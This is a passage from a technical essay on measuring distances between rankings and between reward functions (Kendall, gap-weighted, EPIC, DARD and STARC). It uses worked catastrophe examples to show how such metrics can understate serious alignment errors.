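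This condition forces all positions to count equally. Suppose that exchanging the top two of three items adds a distance of $x$ and exchanging the bottom two adds a distance of $y$. One can reverse the list by exchanging the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again, or by starting with the bottom pair and alternating in the same way. The intermediate rankings on both routes lie between the original list and its reverse, so both routes must add up to the same distance. Therefore $2x + y = x + 2y$, so $x = y$.

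Farnoud and Milenkovic weakened the condition. When two rankings disagree about more than one pair, they require only that the distances from some ranking between them to each of the two add up to the distance between the two. They also allow a distance of zero between different rankings. The distances that satisfy the new conditions are exactly those that give each pair of neighbouring positions a non-negative weight and take the smallest total weight of exchanges needed to turn one ranking into the other. Because the distance is the smallest possible total, going through a third ranking can never make it smaller.

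Farnoud and Milenkovic give the example of a list of the ten best cities to live in. Exchanging Melbourne and Vienna, in first and second place, seems a bigger change than exchanging Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth. If each exchange of neighboring cities has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, these two exchanges have weights of 1 and 0.73. (The paper prints 0.66, which is the weight one place further down.) The weights don't have to fall from top to bottom. They also point out that readers of a list of a hundred cities may care more about the best ten and the worst ten than about places 41 to 60, so the weights can be high at both ends and low in the middle.

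### Utility gaps as weights

Anyone applying these formulas to values has to decide what to use in place of relevance. Using utilities as the item weights gives absurd results, though they seem the obvious choice. In the five-outcome example, A to D are worth 97 to 100 and E is a catastrophe worth 0. Each swap would add the product of the two outcomes' utilities to the distance, so any swap involving E would add zero. The AI that puts E first would be at distance zero from the person, while the AI that only reverses the four good outcomes would be at 58,211. Item weights suit search because an error about an important page matters, but with values the weight needs to reflect the difference between the two swapped outcomes, which is a property of the pair.

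The utility gap therefore belongs in the pairwise term, and setting $D_{xy} = |u(x) - u(y)|$ in the formula for $K_D$ gives the gap-weighted distance. This distance is therefore symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, even though all the gaps come from one person's utilities. The same gaps can also be used to measure the distance between two AI systems. For example, the AI that swaps D and E and the AI that moves E to the top disagree with each other about three pairs, with gaps of 100, 99 and 98, so the distance between them is 297.

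Stakes-weighted distances have precedents in search evaluation. When items have scores as well as ranks, gap-sensitive measures give more weight to pairs with larger score differences, as Gao and Oard explain in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*. For values, weighting by this difference has a further advantage over other pairwise weights because the resulting distance equals an expected loss.

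The menu model gave this result for the ten pairs in the five-outcome example, and it holds for lists of any length. If the menu is equally likely to be any of $N$ pairs, each swap adds its gap with probability $1/N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \frac{1}{N}\bigl(u(x) - u(y)\bigr) = \frac{G}{N}$$

For errors 1, 2 and 3, the expected regrets are 1.0, 9.7 and 39.4. In this setting, the Kendall distance divided by $N$ is the probability that the AI picks the worse of the two outcomes, regardless of how much worse it is.

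Real choices are not equally likely. If the menu $\{x, y\}$ arises with probability $q_{xy}$, the expected regret becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{\text{swaps}} q_{xy}\,\bigl(u(x) - u(y)\bigr)$$

The weight on each swap is now its full stakes, meaning the gap times the probability that the choice arises. These weights may not satisfy the triangle inequality among outcomes, but the distance between orderings still does, by the proof above.

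Which AI has the higher expected regret can depend on how often each choice arises. Suppose that the choice between D and E arises once in a thousand times and the other nine pairs are equally likely. The AI that swaps only D and E then has an expected regret of about 0.1, and the AI that reverses the top four has one of 1.1. Their expected regrets are equal when the choice between D and E makes up about 1.1% of all choices. Past choices may give a poor estimate of $q_{xy}$, because an AI with more power can bring about choices that nobody has offered it before.

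With larger menus, the weight on a pair is the probability that $x$ is the best outcome available and the AI picks $y$. That probability depends on the rest of the AI's ordering, so one can no longer fix the weights before looking at the AI. (Regret over whole policies raises further difficulties, which researchers have studied for reward functions.)

Two agents can also rank outcomes in the same order and still choose differently once another consideration enters. Bhamidipati and Pal, in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, describe two scoring systems that rank a pair of items the same way, one with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and the other with 0.6 and 0.5. If a third score adds 0.3 to the first item and 0.5 to the second, the first system still prefers the first item, at 1.0 to 0.9, but the second system now prefers the other item. They therefore generalise the Kendall distance to compare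 the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The gap-weighted distance uses only the person's spacing, so an AI that ranks every outcome correctly has a distance of zero, even if it values E only slightly less than D and would accept E for a small side benefit.

### Errors at the bottom of the list

Most weighted distances from web search give the most weight to the top of the list, because few users look further. In an AI's preference ordering, the bottom holds the outcomes the AI most needs to avoid, and swapping two of them can be very harmful when no better outcome is available.

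The table shows how Farnoud and Milenkovic's distance for each of the three errors changes under three sets of position weights. Each set has four weights, one for each pair of neighbouring positions in the five-outcome list, ordered from top to bottom.

| Error | Top-heavy: 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | Both ends: 1, 0, 0, 1 | Utility gaps: 1, 1, 1, 97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (reverses the top four) | 2.75 | 1 | 6 |
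| 2 (swaps D and E) | 0.125 | 1 | 97 |
| 3 (moves E to the top) | 1.875 | 2 | 100 |

With top-heavy weights, error 2 has by far the smallest distance. An AI that only exchanged A and B would be eight times as far from the person, though that exchange loses only one point. Even error 3, which puts the catastrophe first, has a smaller distance than a shuffle of four nearly equal outcomes. In the extreme case, where only the top exchange has weight, error 2 has a distance of zero.

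Weighting both ends helps, and error 3 now ranks as the worst. But errors 1 and 2 tie, because the weights do not reflect that the gap at the bottom is 97 times the gap at the top. Only the last column, whose weights are the utility gaps between neighbouring outcomes, puts the errors in the same order as the gap-weighted distance. So position weights can represent stakes, but whoever sets them needs to know the utilities first.

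Top-heavy weights cause a related problem when several people's rankings are combined into one. Farnoud and Milenkovic count it as an advantage that their method can overrule a few very low rankings. In one of their examples, two of five voters rank a candidate first, one ranks it second and two rank it last. The candidate comes second in the combined ranking under the Kendall distance, but first under top-heavy weights. That may be sensible for web pages, since users who dislike a page can skip it. But if the candidates are futures, and the two voters ranked one last because they expect it to be a catastrophe, their votes contain the most important information to preserve.

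### Weights presuppose the true values

The main objection to weighting the distance is that it requires the person's true utilities, and alignment is hard largely because nobody can write those down. An engineer who had them could give them to the AI directly and would need a distance much less.

Vigna raises the same problem for search. Weighting a swap by the importance of the items requires an outside ground truth for their importance. When there is none, he computes the coefficient twice, taking importance from each ranking in turn, and averages the results. This is reasonable for two measures of a web page's importance, since neither has more authority than the other. It makes little sense for comparing a person's ranking with an AI's, because the AI's mistakes would then affect how much each mistake counts.

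Part of the objection also applies to the Kendall distance, which needs the person's true ordering. And evaluating an AI requires less knowledge than specifying its goals. The judges at Yahoo could grade five results for a query without being able to write down what makes a page relevant in general. Similarly, a person may be able to say how bad a particular outcome would be without a theory of value. But judges can read a web page in a minute, whereas people have no experience of many of the outcomes that matter most for advanced AI.

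At least three methods need less than the full utilities. The simplest is to sort outcomes into coarse severity classes and count only the swaps that cross from one class to another. Farnoud and Milenkovic discuss a version of this for web search, with weights that penalise a link only for moving from one page of results to another. In the five-outcome example, if a person can say only that E is catastrophic and the other four are fine, the three errors get distances of 0, 1 and 4, which puts them in the same order as the full utilities do.

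The method fails if someone puts an outcome in the wrong class. Suppose they class D with E. The distances become 3, 0 and 3, so the AI that prefers a catastrophe to a good outcome now appears perfect. With more than two classes, one also has to decide how many moderate errors are as bad as one catastrophic error, which brings back the question of relative utilities. An evaluator can avoid that by reporting the number of swaps across each boundary separately, but then there is no longer a single distance.

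A second approach is to take the largest distance over every set of utilities that might be right. How well this works depends on how much the person can rule out. Suppose she knows only her ordering, with A at 100 and E at 0. The largest possible gap-weighted distances for errors 1, 2 and 3 are then 400, 100 and 400. Error 1 reaches 400 if A and B are worth 100 and C and D are worth 0, which she can't rule out. This approach is hardly better than counting swaps, and it again makes error 2 the mildest.

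Suppose she can also roughly judge that A, B, C and D are all within 10 points of one another. The distance is then at most 40 for error 1, between 90 and 100 for error 2, and between 370 and 400 for error 3. These ranges don't overlap, so she can be certain of the order of the three errors without knowing the exact utilities of B, C and D. This seems to me the best answer to the objection, to the extent that people can make such judgments reliably. Comparing errors may require only bounds on the gaps, and the bounds can be quite loose when the stakes differ this much. If people can't bound the gaps at all, almost any swap could be disastrous in the worst case.

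The remaining option is to report the distance under several weightings. Vigna compared weights with three rates of decay: logarithmic, $1/r$ and quadratic. He found that the logarithmic results were too close to the unweighted coefficient to add much, while the quadratic results were too weakly related to it. The exact choice of weighting matters less if an AI's error looks serious under every plausible one, and any differences between the results show which utilities are worth measuring more carefully. An evaluator should choose the weightings before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever one makes the AI look good. Comparing weightings does not help if nobody realises that some outcome would be a catastrophe, because they will all agree and be wrong.

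### The case for counting every swap equally

The Kendall distance needs only ordinal data. A person can often say which of two outcomes she prefers but not by how much, and asking her about lotteries over outcomes she has never experienced may produce numbers that mean little. Gao, Bagdouri and Oard, in an abstract listed on the research portal CPS-VO, call rank correlation appropriate when only the order of preference is important. The Kendall distance also counts every pairwise disagreement equally, so an evaluator has no weights to adjust.

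A wrong weight also cannot affect the Kendall distance. Suppose someone measures the utility of D as 5 when it is really 97. The gap-weighted distance of error 1 changes from 10 to 286 and that of error 2 from 97 to 5, so a single bad measurement reverses the comparison. The Kendall distances stay at 6 and 1, but this stability helps little in this example because they already ranked the two errors in the wrong order.

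Some kinds of noise also affect the count. Bhamidipati and Pal note that if two items are tied, a tiny measurement error is equally likely to make them count as an agreement or a disagreement. Suppose an AI has learned correctly that E is the worst outcome but orders A, B, C and D at random. It has three swaps on average, while the AI that confuses D with E has one. But its gap-weighted distance averages 5, compared with 97 for the other AI. Gap weights reduce the effect of near ties, which people and AI systems are also most likely to get wrong by accident.

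How far equal counting can mislead depends on how much the gaps vary. If every gap lies between $m$ and $M$, then

$$mK \;\leq\; G \;\leq\; MK$$

An AI with more than $M/m$ times as many swaps as another must therefore also have the larger gap-weighted distance. This can be useful when outcomes are few and evenly spaced. With four such outcomes the ratio is 3, so an AI with four swaps must be further away than an AI with one. But the ratio grows with the list, reaching 499 for 500 evenly spaced outcomes. In the five-outcome example it is already 100, and a list of five can have at most ten swaps, so the rule cannot rank two AIs that each have at least one swap.

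## Distances between reward functions in EPIC, DARD and STARC

Engineers who train an AI by reinforcement learning give it a reward function rather than a ranked list of outcomes. The function assigns a number to each step the AI takes, and the AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When a task is too complicated for anyone to write the function by hand, a program can learn it from people's demonstrations or their choices between examples. The learned function usually contains mistakes, and engineers want to know how serious these are before they train an AI on it.

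The obvious way to test a learned reward function is to train an AI on it and watch how the AI behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) and point out several problems with it. Training is slow, and bad behaviour may be the result of the training rather than the reward function. Good behaviour can also mislead, because an AI with a bad swap low in its ordering, like the one that swaps D and E in the five-outcome example, behaves perfectly until the better outcomes are out of reach. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions without training an AI on either. DARD (2022) and STARC (2023) are attempts to improve on EPIC.

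### How a reward function ranks policies

At each moment an agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. These three together make up a transition, and the reward function gives it a number $R(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it collects on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

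The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Every reward function ranks all possible policies from the highest value of $J$ to the lowest.

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this distance can be large when two reward functions give the same ordering and small when they give opposite orderings. Suppose the person's rewards for the five outcomes are their values, 100, 99, 98, 97 and 0. An AI whose rewards are ten times as large orders the outcomes exactly as the person does, but its $L_2$ distance is about 1,773. If the person's rewards are instead divided by 1,000, so that they run from 0 to 0.1, and the AI's are the same numbers with a minus sign, the AI's ordering is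 the exact reverse of the person's, but the distance is only 0.39. The earlier bound, that an error of at most $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$, still holds here, but it is useless because $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which allows a loss of 0.4, while the best and worst outcomes differ by only 0.1.

Multiplying by a positive number is one change that leaves the ordering of policies alone. Another is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds the discounted change in that number to every reward:

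$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A robot might earn points for each step towards a door and lose them for each step back, on top of its reward for going through. Over a whole run, these extra points cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, the term for the starting state, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

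The ranking of policies also stays the same if rewards move between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, it makes no difference whether the rewards are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. The reward for a transition that can't happen can be anything. Skalse and colleagues call this change $S'$-redistribution. By a theorem they take from earlier work, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. A distance that tracks behaviour must be zero between any two such functions, so it is a pseudometric.

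### Canonical form and correlation in EPIC

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by turning each reward function into a canonical form without any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters stand for independent random states and actions, drawn from distributions that the evaluator chooses. The three terms in brackets are the average reward for leaving $s'$, the average reward for leaving $s$, and the average reward over all transitions.

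A world with two states shows how the shaping cancels. Start with a reward function that pays nothing for any transition, and shape it with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(1) = 0$ and $\Phi(2) = 10$. Moving from state 1 to state 2 now pays 9 and moving back pays −10. Staying in state 1 pays 0 and staying in state 2 pays −1. The average is 4.5 for transitions that start in state 1, −5.5 for those that start in state 2, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from 1 to 2 is then

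$$9 + 0.9 \times (-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0$$

and the other three transitions come to zero as well. The four numbers look like incentives, but no policy can gain from them.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical reward functions, over transitions from what Gleave and colleagues call a coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

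The result is 0 when the two reward functions have a correlation of 1, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when their correlation is -1. Correlation doesn't depend on units or zero points, so this step removes differences in scale.

EPIC can detect differences that a rollout would miss. On a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions, Path and Cliff, that have the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to keep away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, though agents trained on the non-slippery grid would behave identically. EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, so an evaluator can obtain a good stand-in for the true reward once, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$, and compare every later candidate with it. A candidate's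 distance to the true reward is at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance to the stand-in.

### One catastrophe among 101 outcomes

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 101 outcomes. Fifty are worth +1, fifty are worth −1, and one is worth −100. A learned reward function scores the first hundred correctly and gives the last a 0. It has placed a catastrophe above fifty mildly bad outcomes, which makes 50 swaps among 5,050 pairs, or about 1%. (The person is indifferent within each group of fifty. Without those ties the figure is 1.9%.)

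In a one-step problem the canonical form only subtracts a constant, which correlation ignores, so EPIC is just the Pearson distance. If the coverage distribution gives every outcome the same probability, the true rewards have a variance of 99.0, the learned rewards have a variance of 0.990, and the covariance is also 0.990. Therefore

$$\rho = \frac{0.990}{\sqrt{99.0 \times 0.990}} \approx 0.10, \qquad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.90}{2}} \approx 0.67$$

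This is almost as far away as an unrelated reward function, though 99% of pairs are in the right order. (The gap-weighted ranking distance comes to 33% of its maximum.)

The correlation depends on the coverage distribution. If the catastrophe has probability $p$ and the other hundred outcomes are equally likely, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1 + 10{,}000p}$.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Correlation | Pearson distance |
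| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 101 (uniform) | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 0.05 |

The learned reward function is the same in every row. It looks almost correct in the last row because the evaluator hardly ever samples the one outcome on which the two reward functions disagree. An evaluator who estimates $p$ from records of past behaviour will usually get a tiny number, since people take care to avoid catastrophes. But if the +1 outcomes were unavailable, an AI trained on this reward function would always choose the catastrophe over any of the −1 outcomes and lose 99 points.

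Gleave and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulated maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward function, Mirage, that matches the true one except near a distant spot, which it rewards more than the goal. With coverage from an agent moving at random, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward. A learned reward function that yielded near-expert agents when used for training was further away, at 0.036. With coverage from an expert, which never went near the spot, Mirage's distance fell to 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

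Mixing expert and random behaviour raised Mirage's distance to 0.40, because the expert's moves led round the wall and the random ones then strayed from the goal. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but concede that no black-box test can predict anything about transitions it doesn't cover. Unlike them, an evaluator of a learned reward function doesn't know where a mirage is hidden.

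They did prove a guarantee. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\leq\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

The left side is the regret. $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. In the 101-outcome example, an AI without access to the +1 outcomes chooses the catastrophe with probability 1. If the catastrophe's coverage is one in a million, $K$ must be at least a million, and the bound is at least 800,000 points, while the possible loss is 99. Even under uniform coverage, the bound is more than 10,000. It holds in both cases but is too large to be reassuring.

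### Realistic transitions in DARD

Because EPIC's canonical form draws states independently, it uses rewards for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since such transitions may become possible later. But a learned reward function has had no data on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages it in with the rest.

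Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that the model predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is a state that it predicts after $s'$. Shaping still cancels, and the last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

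Wulfe and colleagues first tested DARD on an agent that has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on one learned reward function scored 12.0, better than the 9.6 scored by agents trained on the true reward. With coverage from random actions, that function's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about what one would expect of an unrelated function, and its DARD distance was 0.03. They then compared two learned reward functions for a simulated robot arm. Agents trained on the first scored 82.3, and agents trained on the second scored 32.8. The EPIC distances were 0.182 for the first and 0.165 for the second, so the worse function appeared closer to the true reward. The DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which is the right order, but they were too close together to show that agents trained on the second function scored less than half as much.

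DARD relies on the environment behaving in deployment much as it did during evaluation. Wulfe and colleagues found it unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps, because it then picks up noise. Skalse and colleagues note that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, and they describe a case in which it is positive although the two reward functions agree on every transition that can happen. Their case requires the evaluator to compute the correlation over independently drawn states. Wulfe and colleagues used states from actual runs, so the objection is weaker for their version, though they admit that one term of the formula can still include slightly unrealistic transitions.

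Choosing between EPIC and DARD is partly a choice of which options to include when comparing reward functions. EPIC includes things that are impossible today but that an AI may one day be able to do, so it relies on rewards that are mostly guesswork. DARD has better data but leaves those options out, and for a powerful AI they may be the ones that lead to catastrophe.

### Three steps and two guarantees in STARC

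STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that all follow the same recipe. It starts with a canonicalisation function $c$, a linear map that gives two reward functions the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. (EPIC and DARD aim to remove only the shaping.) One such map, value-adjusted levelling or VAL, works with any fixed policy $\pi$:

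$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

Here $\tau$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from $s$ onwards. The formula measures how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout.

The evaluator then divides the canonical reward function by its size, $n(c(R))$, which removes the scaling. The size can be any norm, such as $L_1$, the sum of the absolute values, or $L_2$. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies has size zero and stays at zero. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised functions with a metric $m$, which can be a norm or anything that stays within constant factors of one:

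$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\bigl(s(R_1), s(R_2)\bigr), \qquad s(R) = \frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

The reason for these steps is geometric. One can describe a policy by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. A reward function therefore defines a direction across the set of all such lists, and a STARC metric varies with the angle between two of these directions.

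Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance. It is sound if there is a positive constant $U$ such that, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\leq\; U \cdot \Bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

Think of $R_1$ as the true reward and $R_2$ as the learned one. The learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, and the left side is what the person loses if the AI moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The bracket is the range, the difference in true value between the best policy and the worst. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

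$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\geq\; L \cdot \Bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Bigr) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

Completeness also requires two reward functions that are both indifferent between all policies to be at distance zero. Soundness prevents a reward function that could cause a large relative loss from being arbitrarily close to the true one, while completeness ensures that a harmless reward function isn't far from the true one.

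Every STARC metric is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof of soundness builds on the $2\varepsilon$ argument. If two standardised reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on any transition, the values of any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that scores higher than another under the learned reward can then be worse under the true reward by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and undoing the normalisation introduces the range into this bound.

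Any two distances that are both sound and complete are also equivalent, in the sense that each is at most a constant times the other. Let $W$ be the worst-case regret as a share of the range. Completeness of $d_1$ gives $L_1 d_1 \leq W$ and soundness of $d_2$ gives $W \leq U_2 d_2$, so

$$d_1 \;\leq\; \frac{U_2}{L_1}\, d_2$$

and the same argument works with the two exchanged. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics significantly, and that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions.

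EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. It isn't sound because two reward functions can rank all policies in opposite ways and still have an EPIC distance near zero. This happens when both include the same enormous rewards for transitions that can't happen, because the shared rewards dominate the correlation. Gleave and colleagues could answer that they included those transitions because they might happen in another environment. They also proved that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is zero for any pair of reward functions. STARC gets its stronger guarantees by fixing the environment in advance.

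### What the constants leave open

The theorems show that $U$ and $L$ exist for each STARC metric, but do not give their values. The 101-outcome example shows how much the values matter. In a one-step problem, the Pearson distance is a STARC metric as long as the coverage distribution gives every outcome some probability. It canonicalises rewards by subtracting their weighted average and normalises them by dividing by the standard deviation. The metrics in the earlier table are therefore all sound, complete and equivalent to one another, including the one that gives a distance of 0.05.

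The worst case for this learned reward function is a choice between the catastrophe and a coin toss between a +1 outcome and a −1 outcome. The learned reward values both at 0. Their true values are −100 and 0, so the person could lose 100 points out of a range of 101, or 99%. For the soundness inequality to hold, $U$ must be at least 1.5 under uniform coverage, about 20 when the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, and about 20,000 when it has a probability of one in a trillion. A distance of 0.05 would limit the loss to 7.5% of the range if $U$ were 1.5, but only to 100% of the range if $U$ were 20.

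The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the proof increases the constant further in problems with longer horizons. This factor is 20 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Equivalent metrics can also differ on which of two errors is worse. The table adds two more learned reward functions. One scores the catastrophe correctly but scores five of the +1 outcomes as −1, and the other reverses the scores of all hundred ordinary outcomes.

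| Learned reward function | Worst-case regret (share of range) | Distance, uniform coverage | Distance, catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe scored as 0 | 99% | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Five good outcomes scored as −1 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| All ordinary outcomes reversed | 4% | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Both sets of distances come from STARC metrics, but in the last column the error with by far the largest regret has the smallest distance. Anyone using such a distance to argue that a reward function is nearly right would have to state the metric, estimate $U$ for it and check that the resulting bound is well below 100%.

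### The experiment with random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances predict regret. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and compared 223 pseudometrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two random reward functions are almost always unrelated, so they also took 16 steps along the line from one to the other to get pairs at many distances.

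| Distance | Correlation with regret |
| --- | --- |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC (VAL, $L_2$ for both steps) | 0.856 |
| STARC (VAL, $L_1$ for both steps) | 0.873 |

STARC clearly outperforms the published forms of EPIC and DARD, but part of its lead comes from the choice of norm. DARD's canonical form scores 0.861 with $L_1$ normalisation and a distance weighted by how likely each transition is, which is higher than STARC with $L_2$. The highest score, 0.876, came from a distance that removes potential shaping but not $S'$-redistribution, so it isn't a STARC metric. Correlations for the STARC metrics in the experiment ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although these metrics are all equivalent in theory.

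The regret in this experiment also differs from the regret in the theorems. Skalse and colleagues considered only the best policy for each reward function, and averaged the loss from using each policy under the other reward function. So the correlations don't cover the worst case over all pairs of policies. The reward functions came mostly from a normal distribution, and none was designed to include a rare and very bad outcome. The experiment provides good evidence about ordinary errors, but little about errors like a catastrophe scored as 0.

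A second experiment used a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates put four reward functions in the expected order: a shaped version of the true reward, a version with a second, less important target, a random function and the exact negative. But the estimate for the shaped version was 0.90, although its real distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which always increases the estimate. The noise matters little for ranking reward functions, but it makes the size of the estimate hard to interpret.

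### Dividing by the range

Soundness limits the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues defend this by arguing that the units of a reward function are arbitrary, so the size of a loss means little unless the range is known. For example, losing one point is serious if the whole range is barely more than a point.

Multiplying every true reward by a million leaves a STARC distance unchanged. Ignoring scale in this way is reasonable within a single environment, but across several environments a person's utilities can have a common unit, for instance one measured through lotteries. Suppose one AI chooses background music, where the best and worst policies differ by 2 points, and another runs a chemical plant, where they differ by 2 million. If each could lose half its range, the two have the same relative regret, though the loss at the plant is a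 million times larger.

Dividing regret by the range can also make an error look small when a much worse outcome was possible. The AI that reverses all hundred ordinary outcomes swaps 2,500 of the 5,050 pairs, but its worst-case regret is 4% of the range because the catastrophe, which it correctly ranks last, stretches the range to 101. If the catastrophe can't happen where people use the AI, the range shrinks to 2, and the AI's regret equals the full range on every choice between a good and a bad outcome. Reporting the range in the person's own units next to the distance would solve part of this problem, but it would require measuring the range.

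### Policies that nobody would choose

The worst case in the soundness inequality covers every pair of policies that the learned reward ranks wrongly, including policies that no competent agent would follow. When all 101 outcomes are available, an AI that scores the catastrophe as 0 picks a +1 outcome and loses nothing. The 99% regret comes from comparing two options that the AI would reject. A developer who is sure that the AI will always find the best policy and always have a good outcome available could fairly call this measure too strict.

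Developers can rarely be sure of either. Training often stops before it finds the best policy. The learned reward gives a half-trained AI that starts from the coin toss no reason to avoid moving to the catastrophe. The worst case also gives some protection when the menu of available outcomes shrinks, because it includes policies that never reach a +1 outcome. EPIC's bound covers only the best policies for the two reward functions, but it holds in any environment.

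Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they use "a fairly strong definition of regret" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics. One candidate is expected regret over menus, which would weight the AI's error by how often the good outcomes are missing from the menu. But someone would have to supply those probabilities, and a low guess would again give the catastrophe almost no weight.

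### Incomplete data and later work

Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorems and studied what happens when the data are inadequate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use STARC metrics to study programs that infer a person's reward function from behaviour. These programs need a model of how people act on their preferences, and the usual models have known errors. For example, most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people don't. Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and derive the conditions under which it does. This is the fragility question applied one step earlier in the process, and answering it requires a distance to define "slight" and "large".

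*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers reward functions that people learn now and use later, in an environment they haven't yet seen. It allows measures of dissimilarity that are not metrics, which is sensible because regret is one-sided.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. On a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If an evaluator knows the rewards for only a small sample, EPIC's averages often fail to cancel the shaping completely, because that requires the states at the start and end of a transition to follow the same distribution. DARD has a similar weakness. The paper proposes a pseudometric, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which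 adds further averages to the canonical form to handle uneven samples.

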